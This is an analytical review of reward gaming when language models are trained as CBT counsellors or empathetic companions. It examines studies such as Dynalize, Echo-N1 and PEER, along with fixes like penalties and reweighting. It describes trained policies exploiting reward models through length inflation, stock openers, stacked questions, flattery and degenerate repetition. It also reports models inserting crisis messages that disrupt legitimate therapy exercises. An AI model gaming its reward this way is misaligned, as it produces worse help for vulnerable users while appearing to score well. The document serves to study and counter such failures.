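The problem might come from scoring single replies, since a reward model that processes one reply at a time cannot penalise the counsellor for starting with "Okay" when the last three replies did too. Baldo and colleagues therefore had the policy continue its own conversations for up to four replies, with another language model playing the client. The reward model scored each reply based on the whole conversation up to that point, and the policy's reward was the average of these scores.

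The MindEval score again rose, then fell, while the reward kept climbing. Stacked questions and option menus came back, along with more open flattery, such as calling a client's idea "clever" or "perfect". The reward model could now detect repetition within a conversation but evidently didn't penalize it enough. Dynalize kept the MindEval score high in this run too.

The penalty in this version deducts points only once for each listed behaviour, however many of the policy's replies show it. After the first stacked question, others add no further deduction, but each can still raise the average score. The policy might therefore learn to avoid a habit completely in some conversations and overuse it in others. This is an inference from the formula, and the team reports no such pattern.

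The team also tried to correct the reward model itself. They took training replies that triggered no penalties and that the original reward model had ranked in its top quarter, and paired each with a reply to the same conversation that triggered at least one penalty. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 before retraining the reward model.

The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, barely up from 78.48%. The MindEval score of a fresh policy trained on this model again rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing.

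Baldo and colleagues say that the habits in this run were mostly different from the original ones, and conclude that correcting known biases leaves others to exploit. Some entries in the new list support this, such as one-word farewells like "Night.", which almost reverse the old problem of long replies. The new pairs may have taught the reward model to prefer shorter replies, and the policy may then have exploited that preference.

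But many entries describe familiar problems. Stacked questions appear again under the same title, and at least five other entries describe lengthy restatement, option menus, chained questions or unrequested explanations. A simpler explanation for these is that the new pairs did not remove the old bias. The team had chosen the preferred replies partly for their high scores from the original reward model, so the new data may also have passed on biases that the penalties didn't cover. One retraining attempt on data selected this way doesn't show that retraining always fails.

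*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows in a controlled experiment that one bias can replace another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO on a public reward model and deducted points for length. The replies became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and answers to open-ended factual questions became less accurate. Neither side effect appeared in training without the deduction. The paper also proves that scores on a fixed set of test replies cannot show whether a bias has disappeared or been replaced by another. The nearly identical accuracy of the two counselling reward models therefore could not show which had happened, and the new training run was the right test.

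The same risk applies to Dynalize, since each penalty changes which behaviours earn reward. Checking for new habits every few steps reduces the risk, but only for habits that a language model can recognize in a small sample of replies. The MindEval results are reassuring because the policy trained with penalties ended ahead on all five axes.

### Does the decline reflect more than length?

Baldo and colleagues used an optional MindEval judge prompt with guidelines on length. Pombal and colleagues, who introduced the prompt, write that it instructs the judge to lower the marks on every axis if more than 10% of the counsellor's replies exceed four sentences. The policy trained on the reward model alone wrote longer replies, so the judge may have lowered the policy's marks for clinical accuracy and professional conduct mainly because of their length.

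The effect could be large enough to explain the whole decline. When Pombal and colleagues switched to the length prompt, the four best models in their test each lost about 0.6 points, twice the fall in the counselling run. Each lost most on AI-specific communication, as the counselling policy did. Judging the same conversations with the default prompt would help separate length from other faults, but Baldo and colleagues don't report doing this.

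Even if length explains most of the fall, the policy still gamed its reward. Long replies can burden a client, and one of the psychologists who annotated conversations for Pombal and colleagues complained of "having to re-read it multiple times". Another objected that a chatbot had offered four options to a severely depressed patient with little energy. The length rule can't explain the rise of "Okay", because the team counted the word directly. It is still uncertain how much the counselling deteriorated apart from becoming wordier.

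### One language model in three roles

GLM 5.2 played the patients, judged the conversations and wrote the penalties. A policy trained to avoid what GLM 5.2 penalizes might score well simply because GLM 5.2 is also the judge. To test this, the team had two other language models rate the same conversations.

| Judge | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, end | With Dynalize, end |
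|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.59 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.40 | 4.04 |

All three agree on both the decline and Dynalize's advantage, so a quirk of GLM 5.2 as judge probably doesn't explain either result. But their agreement could also come from a shared bias, or from all three having received the length guidelines.

The check also doesn't show whether using GLM 5.2 as the patient affected the results, because every judge read the same conversations. The psychologists working with Pombal and colleagues noticed that the benchmark's simulated patients opened up quickly and consistently accepted suggestions, whereas real clients often resist or withdraw. If GLM 5.2 behaves the same way, its agreement may hide the harm done by a reply full of suggestions, and Dynalize's short questions may look more productive than they would with a client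 who answers "I don't know".

No clinician compared the two policies. Psychologists could do so blind with even a few hundred replies, and their judgements would also show whether the preferences the reward model learned still hold for the replies it now scores highly.

### Private data and a company benchmark

Outsiders can't rerun the counselling experiment, because the conversations and the reward model are private. The conversations should stay private, since they come from real people, but this means outsiders can't check who labelled them or how often the psychologists agreed. Baldo and colleagues cite the poor agreement that Jafari and colleagues found among psychiatrists as evidence that rubrics are hard to write, but that poor agreement also casts doubt on preference labels.

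Dynalize shares three of its five authors with MindEval. Sword Health (2025) says it built the benchmark for its own development needs. The company also promotes Mind, a mental-health model it trained on clinically annotated data, so it benefits from evidence that its training methods work. It has less reason to exaggerate how easily a policy games its own reward model, so in this respect the decline is more credible than the exact size of Dynalize's gain.

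Baldo and colleagues also found reward gaming when they trained a story-writing policy on public prompts and a public reward model. The policy's benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 56.0 out of 100 as the reward rose. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, the score ended at 60.8.

*One Bias After Another*, an independent study of general chat by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, found that biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five high-quality reward models. Sword Health's reward model is therefore probably not unusual in being exploitable, although its tendency to reward "Okay" may be unusual.

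### When a penalty condemns good counselling

GLM 5.2's instructions name length inflation, stacked questions, "formulaic openers and closers" and templated structure as typical faults, and all of these appear in its lists. The spread of such habits during training is measured, but the judgment that they are faults comes largely from a language model prompted to look for them. Baldo and colleagues mention no clinical review of the penalties.

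The lists also contain near-duplicates. Five penalties in the main run cover unrequested explanations, so one paragraph on how sleep affects mood could trigger several of them and lose half a point for each. This would discourage explanations much more than the developers intended when they set the penalty for a single fault. Some of the five had probably been removed before others were added, which limits the problem. Because of the overlap, the figure of "more than four behaviours per reply" may also count the same fault more than once.

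Explanations are a normal part of CBT. A counsellor may need a few sentences to explain mind reading to the client with the review before asking her to look for it in her own thoughts. The client is unlikely to ask for this explanation because she doesn't yet know the idea exists. A judge could treat those sentences as an "unprompted psychoeducation mini-lecture".

Several other penalties conflict with skills that the CTRS rewards. A counsellor who says "I want to stay with X as the goal" may be keeping to an agreed agenda, but the list penalizes this as needless commentary on the conversation. It also penalizes "tell me if this misses the mark", which invites the client to correct a guess, and unprompted planning for the future, which could include homework. Combining Dynalize with a CTRS reward could therefore make the two scores conflict unless CBT clinicians revised the penalties first.

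MindEval gives some evidence that the penalties did not remove too much explanation. On clinical accuracy, which rewards precise explanations suited to the client, the Dynalize policy scored 3.73, slightly above the 3.66 of the best checkpoint trained without penalties. The score is an average, so some clients may still have needed an explanation and received only another question.

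## Empathy training runs that drifted into length and repetition

Explicit empathy rewards have also led to drift. In one documented run, replies grew until they hit the maximum length, and in another they became more and more alike. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes a companion chatbot trained at the start-up NatureSelect. *PEER* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a model trained for emotional support, which the paper defines as non-professional comfort like that of a friend or relative. Neither model was meant to be a CBT counsellor.

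### A reward model that was right 98% of the time

The NatureSelect team wanted a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to talk like an attentive friend. To get pairs of better and worse replies, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to people's conversations, grade them from 1 to 5, and rewrite the weaker ones into a "golden" version. They then trained two scorers on the same pairs.

WorldPM-72B is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number for a reply. The other scorer, a generative judge with 32 billion parameters, compares two replies, writes an analysis of what the particular user needs, and then picks the better reply.

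| Scorer | Accuracy on pairs like those in training | Accuracy on pairs with another model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B, scalar | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Generative judge, 32B | 93.3% | 69.0% |

The comparison favors WorldPM because the generative judge got credit only if it picked the right reply in both orders. Its accuracy on a single ordering must be between 93.3% and 96.7% on the familiar pairs, still below WorldPM's. On the unfamiliar pairs it must be between 69% and 84.5%, so the judge may have done as well as WorldPM or better.

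WorldPM failed as a reward because the policy's replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps, whatever their content. This happened under both GRPO and its variant DAPO. The team traced the problem to the training pairs, in which the preferred replies were usually longer. Their manual check confirmed that longer replies often were better, so WorldPM had learned a real pattern but given it too much weight.

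A high test score can't reveal this, because the better reply in a test pair is usually also the longer one. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per word. In a test pair with replies of 60 and 40 words, length contributes only 0.2 points, usually to the better reply. A policy that writes 1,000 words gains 9.6 points over the 40-word reply, more than it could gain by asking a good question. Test accuracy measures how often the reward model ranks existing replies correctly, but resistance to gaming depends on how it scores replies that nobody has written yet. Size didn't protect WorldPM, which had more than twice as many parameters as the generative judge, although larger reward models had delayed the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

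With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily and replies did not run to the maximum length. Zhang and colleagues credit the judge's design, but the run differed in other ways, including a second reward for sounding human that could have discouraged thousand-word replies by itself. A steadily rising reward is also weak evidence of quality, because the reward also rises when a model is gaming it.

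### A human-likeness judge that ignored the conversation

To reward replies for sounding human, the team at first prompted existing language models to judge whether a person or a machine had written them. The reward kept rising as the policy's replies became bizarre. One reply told the user that they were the hero in its heart and the light in its eyes, then trailed off into "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled this text human with 95% confidence and attributed the repetition to strong emotion.

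The team collected such replies as a hard test and trained two judges of its own. One received only the reply, and the other also received the conversation.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary test | Accuracy on gamed replies | Result as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% | Not given |
| Trained, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% | Severe gaming |
| Trained, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Usable |

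The reply-only judge was the worse reward, even though it did better on both tests. With this judge, the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored what the user had said. "Ugh, same, I need a nap" sounds human after almost any message, including one from a client who thinks her boss finds her useless. A judge that isn't given the conversation can't penalize that reply for ignoring her concern about her boss.

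The hard test's results were also misleading, even though the team built it from earlier examples of gaming. The test may contain only about 32 replies, since most of the percentages are multiples of 1/32. A judge that detects one policy's methods of gaming may also miss the methods the next policy uses.

The team trained the other judge on mismatched conversations to make it take context into account. They swapped the users' last messages between two dialogues and left the replies in place, so the replies still sounded natural but no longer fit. The same technique might help with EPITOME-style classifiers, whose accuracy hardly depends on the client's post, but nobody in these studies tried it.

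### What delayed the gaming and what may have prevented it

Zhang and colleagues tested several changes to the reward. They had different targets, which matters for what each result can show.

| Change | Model in training | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each reply with a reference answer | Companion, scored by WorldPM | Gaming began after about 4,000 samples, not 3,000 |
| Give a binary reward | Companion, scored by WorldPM | Gaming began later, but still began |
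| Use the generative judge and the human-likeness judge | Companion | No runaway length |
| Multiply the outcome by a reasoning score | The generative judge itself | No decline on held-out pairs |

**Reference answers.** Without a reference, the policy's reward was WorldPM's raw score. With one, it was the probability that the policy's reply beats a fixed, highly rated answer to the same message. In a Bradley-Terry model this is

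reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

where y_ref is the reference answer. The team argues that a strong reference anchors the policy to useful replies. But every reply in a GRPO group has the same reference, so subtracting its score wouldn't by itself change the advantages. The logistic function σ probably accounts for much of the delay. Extending a reply's lead from 4 points to 10 adds 6 to the raw score but less than 0.02 to the probability. GRPO can undo part of this when it divides by the group's standard deviation, because small gaps become large again if all the replies score close together. Length still helps a reply to beat the reference, which may explain why gaming was only postponed.

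A binary reward gives a reply full credit if it beats the reference and nothing if it doesn't. A reply that already wins gains nothing from padding, much as with Empathy-R1's pass mark. But a losing reply can still win by getting longer, so a model can still exploit a length bias.

**The reasoning score.** Here the team makes its strongest claim, that a process score is essential for preventing reward gaming. The generative judge learned through reinforcement learning with this reward:

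R = R_process · r_outcome

The outcome score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The process score runs from 0 to 1 and depends largely on how many of the key reasoning steps the judge covers. In a choice between two replies, guessing is right half the time, so a reward based on the verdict alone rewards many lucky guesses. Multiplying the two scores reduces the reward for a correct verdict with poor reasoning to, say, 0.2, and gives 0 for a wrong verdict even if the reasoning is fluent. If the scores were added, the wrong verdict could still receive a reward of 1.

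When the team removed the process score, the judge's reward soon levelled off and its accuracy on held-out pairs fell, whereas accuracy kept improving with the score. This is good evidence that the process score produces a better judge, but it doesn't show that a companion trained on the judge will stop gaming it, because the team measured only the judge.

Models can also game a process score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a judge in training earned reward when its critiques matched human ones. When the developers measured the share of human points it covered, it produced far too many critiques. After they switched to a measure that also penalized surplus points, the judge repeated identical critiques late in training, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The NatureSelect score also rewards coverage. Multiplication stops a wrong verdict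 from earning anything, but it can't stop the judge from padding a correct one. The NatureSelect team also trained its judge with a length penalty, which may have prevented this.

### A good companion is not a CBT counsellor

On the team's own tests, Echo-N1 succeeded with 14 of 30 simulated users, while the untrained Qwen model succeeded with none. Its conversation-quality score from a panel of four language models also rose from 52 to 75 out of 100. The panel was told to mark down "semantic echo", which means repeating the user's meaning in fancier words, so the gain is some evidence that the model was not relying on formulaic validation. But language models produced all of these scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the training replies, also judged the simulated conversations.

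The empathy judge would probably be a poor reward for CBT. Its instructions warn against "excessive guidance or overly rational responses" when a user needs comfort. In a printed example, a student says that memorizing for an exam is breaking them down. The judge gives 3 points out of 5 to a reply that acknowledges how tough this is and asks whether they are still memorizing, because the question returns to the task. It gives 5 to a reply that calls the work "torture" and offers to find instrumental music. A CBT counsellor might worry that "torture" confirms the student's view of the task, and would want to know what the student expects to happen in the exam.

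When the team plotted the policy's conversations on the same kinds of dimension that MICA later used, they found that it made progress on changing the user's perspective but connected weakly on an emotional level. Elsewhere in the paper, they praise Echo-N1's handling of difficult emotional cases. The policy therefore didn't simply learn to comfort people, and the judge's written criteria don't reliably show what it learned.

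### PEER and the tendency to repeat

The PEER policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, receives a conversation and sometimes a photograph of the person's face. Before replying, it analyses the conversation, infers the person's emotional state and selects a support strategy. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to check this reasoning and the reply together. Each correct step earns 0.5 points, a reply at least as good as a reference earns 0.5, and a complete format earns 1.

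The reply therefore accounts for only half a point out of 3. The reasoning steps count for more, but the reward model often misses mistakes in them. On test data, it caught 67% of faulty analyses of the conversation, 30% of faulty emotional readings and 43% of poor strategies. A policy could earn most of the reward with plausible reasoning and a mediocre reply.

Late in training, the team noticed that the replies were becoming more repetitive. They attribute this to entropy collapse, in which a policy concentrates its probability on ever fewer outputs. They had also set the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, so nothing in the reward resisted the change. Their remedy divides each reply's reward by its redundancy:

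r̃ᵢ = rᵢ / [(1 + τ · sᵢʰⁱ)(1 + τ · sᵢⁱⁿ)]

Here rᵢ is the original reward, sᵢⁱⁿ is the reply's average similarity to the other replies in its GRPO group, and sᵢʰⁱ is its average similarity to earlier messages in the conversation. Both are cosine similarities between embeddings. The factor τ exempts short replies:

τ = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(L − 5)))

L is the average number of words per reply in the group. τ is about 0.18 at two words, 0.5 at five, and almost 1 at 20, so four near-identical two-word goodbyes lose little.

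Suppose the policy's replies to the client with the review are about 20 words long. A stock reply earns the full 3 points, but its similarity is 0.8 to the rest of the group and 0.5 to the conversation, so its reward falls to 3 / (1.8 × 1.5), or 1.11. A more distinctive reply earns 2.5 points because the reward model ranks it below the reference. Its similarities are 0.4 and 0.5, so its final reward is 1.19, higher than the stock reply's. Because the points are divided, a reply that earns none can't gain by being unusual.

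The formula can't detect an opener that recurs across clients, and like Dynalize's penalties, it has little effect once every reply in a group shares the same opener. The conversation term may also penalize specificity. A question about what the boss did after the answer overlaps more with the client's message than "That sounds really hard," and guided discovery depends on using the client's own words. But the term should also discourage long restatements, so its net effect on CBT is uncertain.

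### Did PEER lose variety?

The table gives the scores before and after each stage. Language models rated diversity, empathy and safety on the ESC-Eval benchmark. SAGE tracks a simulated person's emotional state. Self-BLEU measures shared wording between replies, so a lower score means more varied replies.

| Measure | Untrained, ordinary prompt | Untrained, structured prompt | After fine-tuning on examples | After reinforcement learning | With reweighting |
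|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 77.4 | 61.3 | 62.6 | 67.9 | 78.5 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.264 | 0.204 | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Empathy | 91.2 | 87.3 | 79.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| Safety | 98.8 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 96.3 | 91.6 |
| SAGE | 72.5 | 68.4 | 26.0 | 73.5 | 85.1 |

The team writes that reinforcement learning tends to reduce diversity, but its table shows diversity rising from 62.6 to 67.9. Diversity may have peaked earlier in the run and then declined, which would fit the repetition they noticed late in training. They publish no scores from intermediate checkpoints to measure that repetition.

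The structured prompt, which asks for three reasoning steps and a short, colloquial reply, caused the largest loss of diversity, lowering the untrained model's score by 16 points. Reweighting raised diversity about 11 points above plain reinforcement learning, and the SAGE score rose by almost 12. Plain reinforcement learning only returned the SAGE and empathy scores to roughly the untrained model's levels with an ordinary prompt.

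Self-BLEU hardly moved during reinforcement learning, but this doesn't rule out a collapse in diversity, because Self-BLEU measures shared wording rather than shared meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that variety of meaning fell in trained language models while a measure of varied wording held steady or rose. A counselling model could likewise keep repeating "your feelings are valid" in different words. The same paper found that related models lost diversity at different stages of training, so reinforcement learning isn't always the cause.

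Reweighting may have made the model less safe, as its safety score fell from 96.3 to 91.6. In a separate test with people disclosing a crisis, the fine-tuned model pointed them to outside help in 40% of replies and the final model in 31%. Good crisis replies resemble one another because most of them should mention a hotline or a professional, so a penalty on similarity could discourage those mentions. This explanation is conjecture. The gap could be due to chance, and the crisis test didn't include the policy trained without reweighting.

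Three annotators compared PEER with other companies' models on 200 cases and found it competitive. They didn't compare the versions with and without reweighting, so there are no human ratings of whether reweighting made replies less formulaic.

### Similar symptoms in 2026

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward gaming. Several reports on related tasks more closely match the drifts seen in the counselling runs.

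*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes the closest case, a policy trained to continue human conversations with a small 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The policy's replies became far too long, needlessly reaffirmed details of the conversation, asked superfluous clarifying questions and copied recent messages word for word. In one example, the policy repeated affirmations and was excessively polite instead of engaging with the other person. These tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which was too expensive to use in training. A stronger judge may therefore help, although the policy was never trained against that one.

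Copying also appeared in a model that plays patients with substance-use problems. In *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026), part of the reward encouraged replies that addressed the counsellor's question and the beliefs assigned to the patient. When trained with only that kind of reward, the policy repeated the prompt verbatim. The emotion-recognition model in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) listed more and more emotion words, because each extra word improved its chance of matching the right answer. Neither is a counselling model, but both show how a reward for mentioning the right things encourages a policy to include as much as it can.

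Other papers on empathy training report no such drift. Empathy-R1's wording became more varied during training. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) judged empathy from the viewpoints of the supporter, the person seeking help and a bystander, and its approach received 70% of the preferences in a blinded user study. That study compared finished models, so it doesn't show whether replies became more alike during training.

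### Penalties for length

The obvious remedy for overlong replies is to penalize length, but the form of the penalty matters. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared subtracting a length penalty from the reward with multiplying the reward by a length factor. Subtraction lowered task performance at every strength tested, while multiplication allowed performance to keep improving.

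In a hypothetical example, a useful 80-word reply scores 0.8 and an empty five-word reply scores 0.1. Subtracting a length penalty of 0.01 per word leaves the useful reply with 0 and the empty one with 0.05, so the policy learns to give empty replies. Dividing each score by 1 + 0.01 per word instead gives 0.44 and 0.10, so the useful reply still scores higher. PEER's redundancy formula also uses division.

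Shorter replies aren't always better. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and others in which two methods of removing length bias from reward models also lowered the models' overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Such prompts include a message from a client who needs an explanation of mind reading, a cognitive distortion.

Adding a length-based reward can also lead a policy to other exploits, as it did with the dialogue simulator.

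## Telling reward gaming from habits the model already had

During training, Baldo and colleagues' counselling policy fell from 3.29 to 2.52 on AI-specific communication, the MindEval axis for faults typical of chatbots. That fall was the evidence that a reward had made the policy more formulaic. The final score alone could not have shown this, because general chat models received similar scores. Pombal and colleagues, who introduced MindEval, reported 2.52 for Gemma3 4B, a small model, and 2.59 for GPT-5. Different judges graded the two studies, so the exact match with Gemma3 4B means little.

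All 12 general models that Pombal and colleagues tested scored lowest on this axis. A stock phrase from a model trained as a counsellor may therefore be a habit it had before that training.

### The same model, before and after

To find out what a reward changed, a developer needs to compare the same model's replies to the same held-out clients before and after training, with the same instructions and sampling settings. Changing the prompt alone lowered the untrained PEER model's diversity by 16 points, a drop that a developer who didn't control for the prompt would have attributed to the reward.

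When testing single replies, you can give the model exactly the same conversation before and after reward training. In whole sessions, only the client's profile stays fixed, because the simulated client responds differently to each version of the model. But whole sessions reveal repetition that you can't see in single replies, so a careful test includes both formats.

The developer can train a third version for just as long on an unrelated reward, such as correct spelling, to help separate the effects of the empathy or CBT reward from those of reinforcement learning in general. If this version's replies become equally repetitive, the counselling reward is probably not the main cause.

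Changes in raw percentages can mislead when habits start at different levels. Suppose training raises one stock opener from 60% of replies to 90%, and another from 5% to 24%. The first gained 30 points and the second 19, but the odds of each rose sixfold, so training strengthened both equally. An opener that starts at 98% can barely increase, so the lack of an increase is little evidence of whether the reward encourages it.

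The number of clients matters too. If half the replies contain a phrase, a sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 about 3.

### What chatbots do without a counselling reward

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues gave the same scripted messages to 17 licensed therapists and the May 2024 versions of seven chatbots. One script described a relationship problem involving both partners' parents. The other described depression and social anxiety, and progressed to suicidal thoughts. Two raters coded what each reply did.

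| Average per participant | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for specific detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

The chatbots wrote 3.6 times as much as the therapists, which accounts for some of these gaps. Per word, they made fewer suggestions. Length can't explain why they asked so few questions, since the therapists asked for detail about seven times as often per word. If a client thought her boss found her useless, these chatbots would probably have given her advice before she learned that the boss's reaction was worth examining. Scholich and colleagues can't show whether the therapists' questions would have helped, because the next scripted message was the same whatever anyone asked.

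Instructing a model to follow CBT doesn't reliably solve this. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, based mainly at Brown University, followed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months. The counsellors wrote CBT prompts for models from GPT-3 to Claude 3 Haiku and tested them in 110 sessions, with themselves as the clients. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model answered client messages from public transcripts.

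In several sessions, the models classified completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. One psychologist complained of "generic and rote definitions pulled from self-help books". This resembles the worksheet-like CBT that an adherence reward might encourage, but no such reward was involved. The prompts may have contributed, since they told the models to apply CBT.

In one simulated session, a client says she feels that she is a burden and that her father wishes she had not been born. The model calls this "a very significant pain" and "quite a heavy burden for you to bear". All three psychologists thought the reply reinforced a belief it should have challenged. The reply would probably earn full marks for interpretation under EPITOME's definitions. However, the reply does describe the belief as a feeling about what her father "might" wish, and the model might have questioned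 the belief later.

The practitioners also objected to phrases such as "I hear you" and "Oh, dear friend. I see you", which they called deceptive empathy. They objected partly because the phrases are formulaic and partly because a model has no self that could hear or see anyone. The second objection would apply equally to a specific acknowledgement such as "I can see why it's still with you", so their judgement is a poor measure of how often a model uses stock phrases. The study is also qualitative and gives no rates to compare with those of a later version of a model.

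In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on two kinds of therapy. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, clients relive a traumatic memory aloud and learn that they can bear the distress. A therapist who soothes them midway encourages them to avoid the memory. Three LLM judges graded each model's replies to 250 client messages from synthetic exposure sessions.

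The largest group was 175 messages that showed signs of a deteriorating mental state. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the four models scored 1.00 for acknowledging distress, and the fourth scored 0.90. For therapeutic appropriateness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.90 and the other three scored between 0.48 and 0.62. When clients were at imminent risk, those three scored between 0.22 and 0.33 for appropriateness, but that result comes from only six messages.

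In one example, a client relives a car crash and rates their distress at 8. The reply that follows the protocol only asks for a new rating. Qwen 3.5's reply instead tells the client that they are "currently safe in this room with me" and suggests taking a slow breath. Three of the models used the words "you are safe" in 34–42% of their replies.

BN and colleagues also used 146 exercises in cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT in which clients challenge a distorted thought and build a more balanced one. One model completed 92% of the ordinary exercises but only 71% of a small set rewritten to sound more severe. Some models abandoned the task or opened with safety advice. If a client thinking about her boss adds that she can't go on, she may therefore get a crisis message, which may be right, but no help with the belief that contributed to her despair.

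BN and colleagues blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general preference training that chat models receive, and particularly its emphasis on safety. That is plausible, but they compare different finished models, not one model before and after safety training. Comforting replies could also come from the models' initial training text or their instructions. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also weaken the simplest version of the claim. It is safety-trained too, yet the judges flagged only 2 of its replies for inserting crisis resources inappropriately, against 139 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

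Scholich and colleagues and the Brown team also studied finished models. The three studies show that chatbots validate distress and leave beliefs unexamined even without a reward for empathy or CBT adherence, but they don't show which stage of training produced this behavior.

### Counting tactics across a conversation

Repetition is easier to measure with a definition of what counts as the same move. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used ten tactics and trained a classifier for each to label every sentence of a reply. The last column gives each classifier's F1 score on human-written replies, where 1 is perfect.

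| Tactic | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss." | 0.87 |
| Assistance | "Can I do anything to help?" | 0.85 |
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that." | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | "You are going to get through this." | 0.79 |
| Information | "Flying is the safest form of travel." | 0.76 |
| Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed." | 0.76 |
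| Questioning | "How are you feeling?" | 0.94 |
| Reappraisal | "That was out of your control." | 0.59 |
| Self-disclosure | "I've had that happen to me before too." | 0.78 |
| Validation | "You're not overreacting." | 0.82 |

They define the stickiness of a tactic T as the probability that it appears in a reply, given that it appeared in the previous one:

stickiness(T) = P(T in reply t | T in reply t − 1)

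Stickiness was between 0.50 and 0.56 in 322 real conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, compared with 0.27 for human supporters in 50 other conversations. The models gave advice in 64–89% of their replies and asked questions in 25–34%, while people asked questions in 42%. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, was almost identical for people and models, so it did not detect the repetition.

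A reply that contains many tactics will repeat some from the previous reply by chance. To check for this, Zhan and colleagues compared how often a tactic appeared when the previous reply had used it and when it had not. For models, the gap between the two rates was large, so the repetition is more than a side effect of long replies. But the people and the models were talking to different clients, and a client who keeps asking for advice will keep getting it. The models are also several generations old.

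Zhan and colleagues also found that users who had stickier conversations were less willing to use the system again (a correlation of −0.29 across 69 conversations). They treat this as direct evidence that repetition has consequences, but it was the only significant result among eight such tests, and a correlation can't show that repetition made users less willing to return.

For CBT, the taxonomy has a more basic gap, because it counts both "What's on your mind?" and "What did your boss do after that answer?" as questioning, although only the second begins to test a belief. Reappraisal, the tactic closest to restructuring a thought, has the least reliable classifier. In one published example, the classifiers put no label on "What might feel like a loss is really just a shift", which is plainly a reappraisal.

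### What a counselling reward added

Zhan and colleagues also compared models before and after training, which the studies of finished chatbots did not do. They trained two small Qwen3 models with GRPO, using PsychoCounsel, a preference reward model built from more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies. Both versions of each model replied at the same 315 points in 50 held-out conversations. A separate LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated the replies from 1 to 5.

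| Measure | 1.7B before | 1.7B after | 4B before | 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 70 | 199 | 75 | 205 |
| Different tactics per reply | 4.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Stickiness | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Stickiness expected by chance | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Encouraging the client to elaborate | 1.55 | 4.56 | 1.64 | 4.85 |
| Overall empathy | 3.60 | 4.42 | 3.75 | 4.62 |

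The row for chance is a rough estimate, calculated as the number of tactics per reply divided by ten, as if all tactics were equally common. After training, stickiness is almost exactly at the chance level. The models apparently learned from the reward to put more tactics into each reply, which raised stickiness. Replies also nearly tripled in length. A penalty reduced the reward for replies over 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), but not for shorter ones.

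Comparing the published replies from before and after training shows which habits were new. In a conversation with a burned-out client who worries about seeming "incapable or ungrateful" to their boss, the 1.7B model says "You're not alone in this" twice before training and again after it. The 4B model's replies also include the idea that seeking help is "a sign of strength, not weakness" both before and after training. Someone who read only the trained models' replies might attribute both habits to the reward.

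Zhan and colleagues print six replies from the untrained models, and none contains a question. The six replies from the trained models contain two to four each. Most of them ask for "one small thing" or a "tiny step", and all three from the 4B model ask what is on the client's mind. None asks the client with burnout why their boss would think them incapable. This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the models to ask several generic questions per reply, although the team chose the examples.

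The run does not show gaming under the working definition, because the independent empathy score rose. But that score gives credit for asking questions and does not measure whether they are useful. The judge and the reward model may both have this weakness.

Zhan and colleagues then added a reward for using different tactics from the previous reply:

D = Σₖ Q(k) · log[Q(k) / P(k)]

Q(k) is the share of tactic k in the new reply and P(k) is its share in the previous one, after adding 0.1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If the previous reply was a single question, another single question scores 0 and a single validating sentence scores about 1.2. This reward could discourage guided discovery, which often needs several questions in a row.

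With this reward, stickiness fell to 0.42 in the 4B model but only returned to its original 0.51 in the 1.7B model. The judge gave both models their highest empathy scores in the study. Listing the tactics in the prompt, along with those already used, lowered stickiness to 0.40 in both models without any training, though with lower empathy scores.

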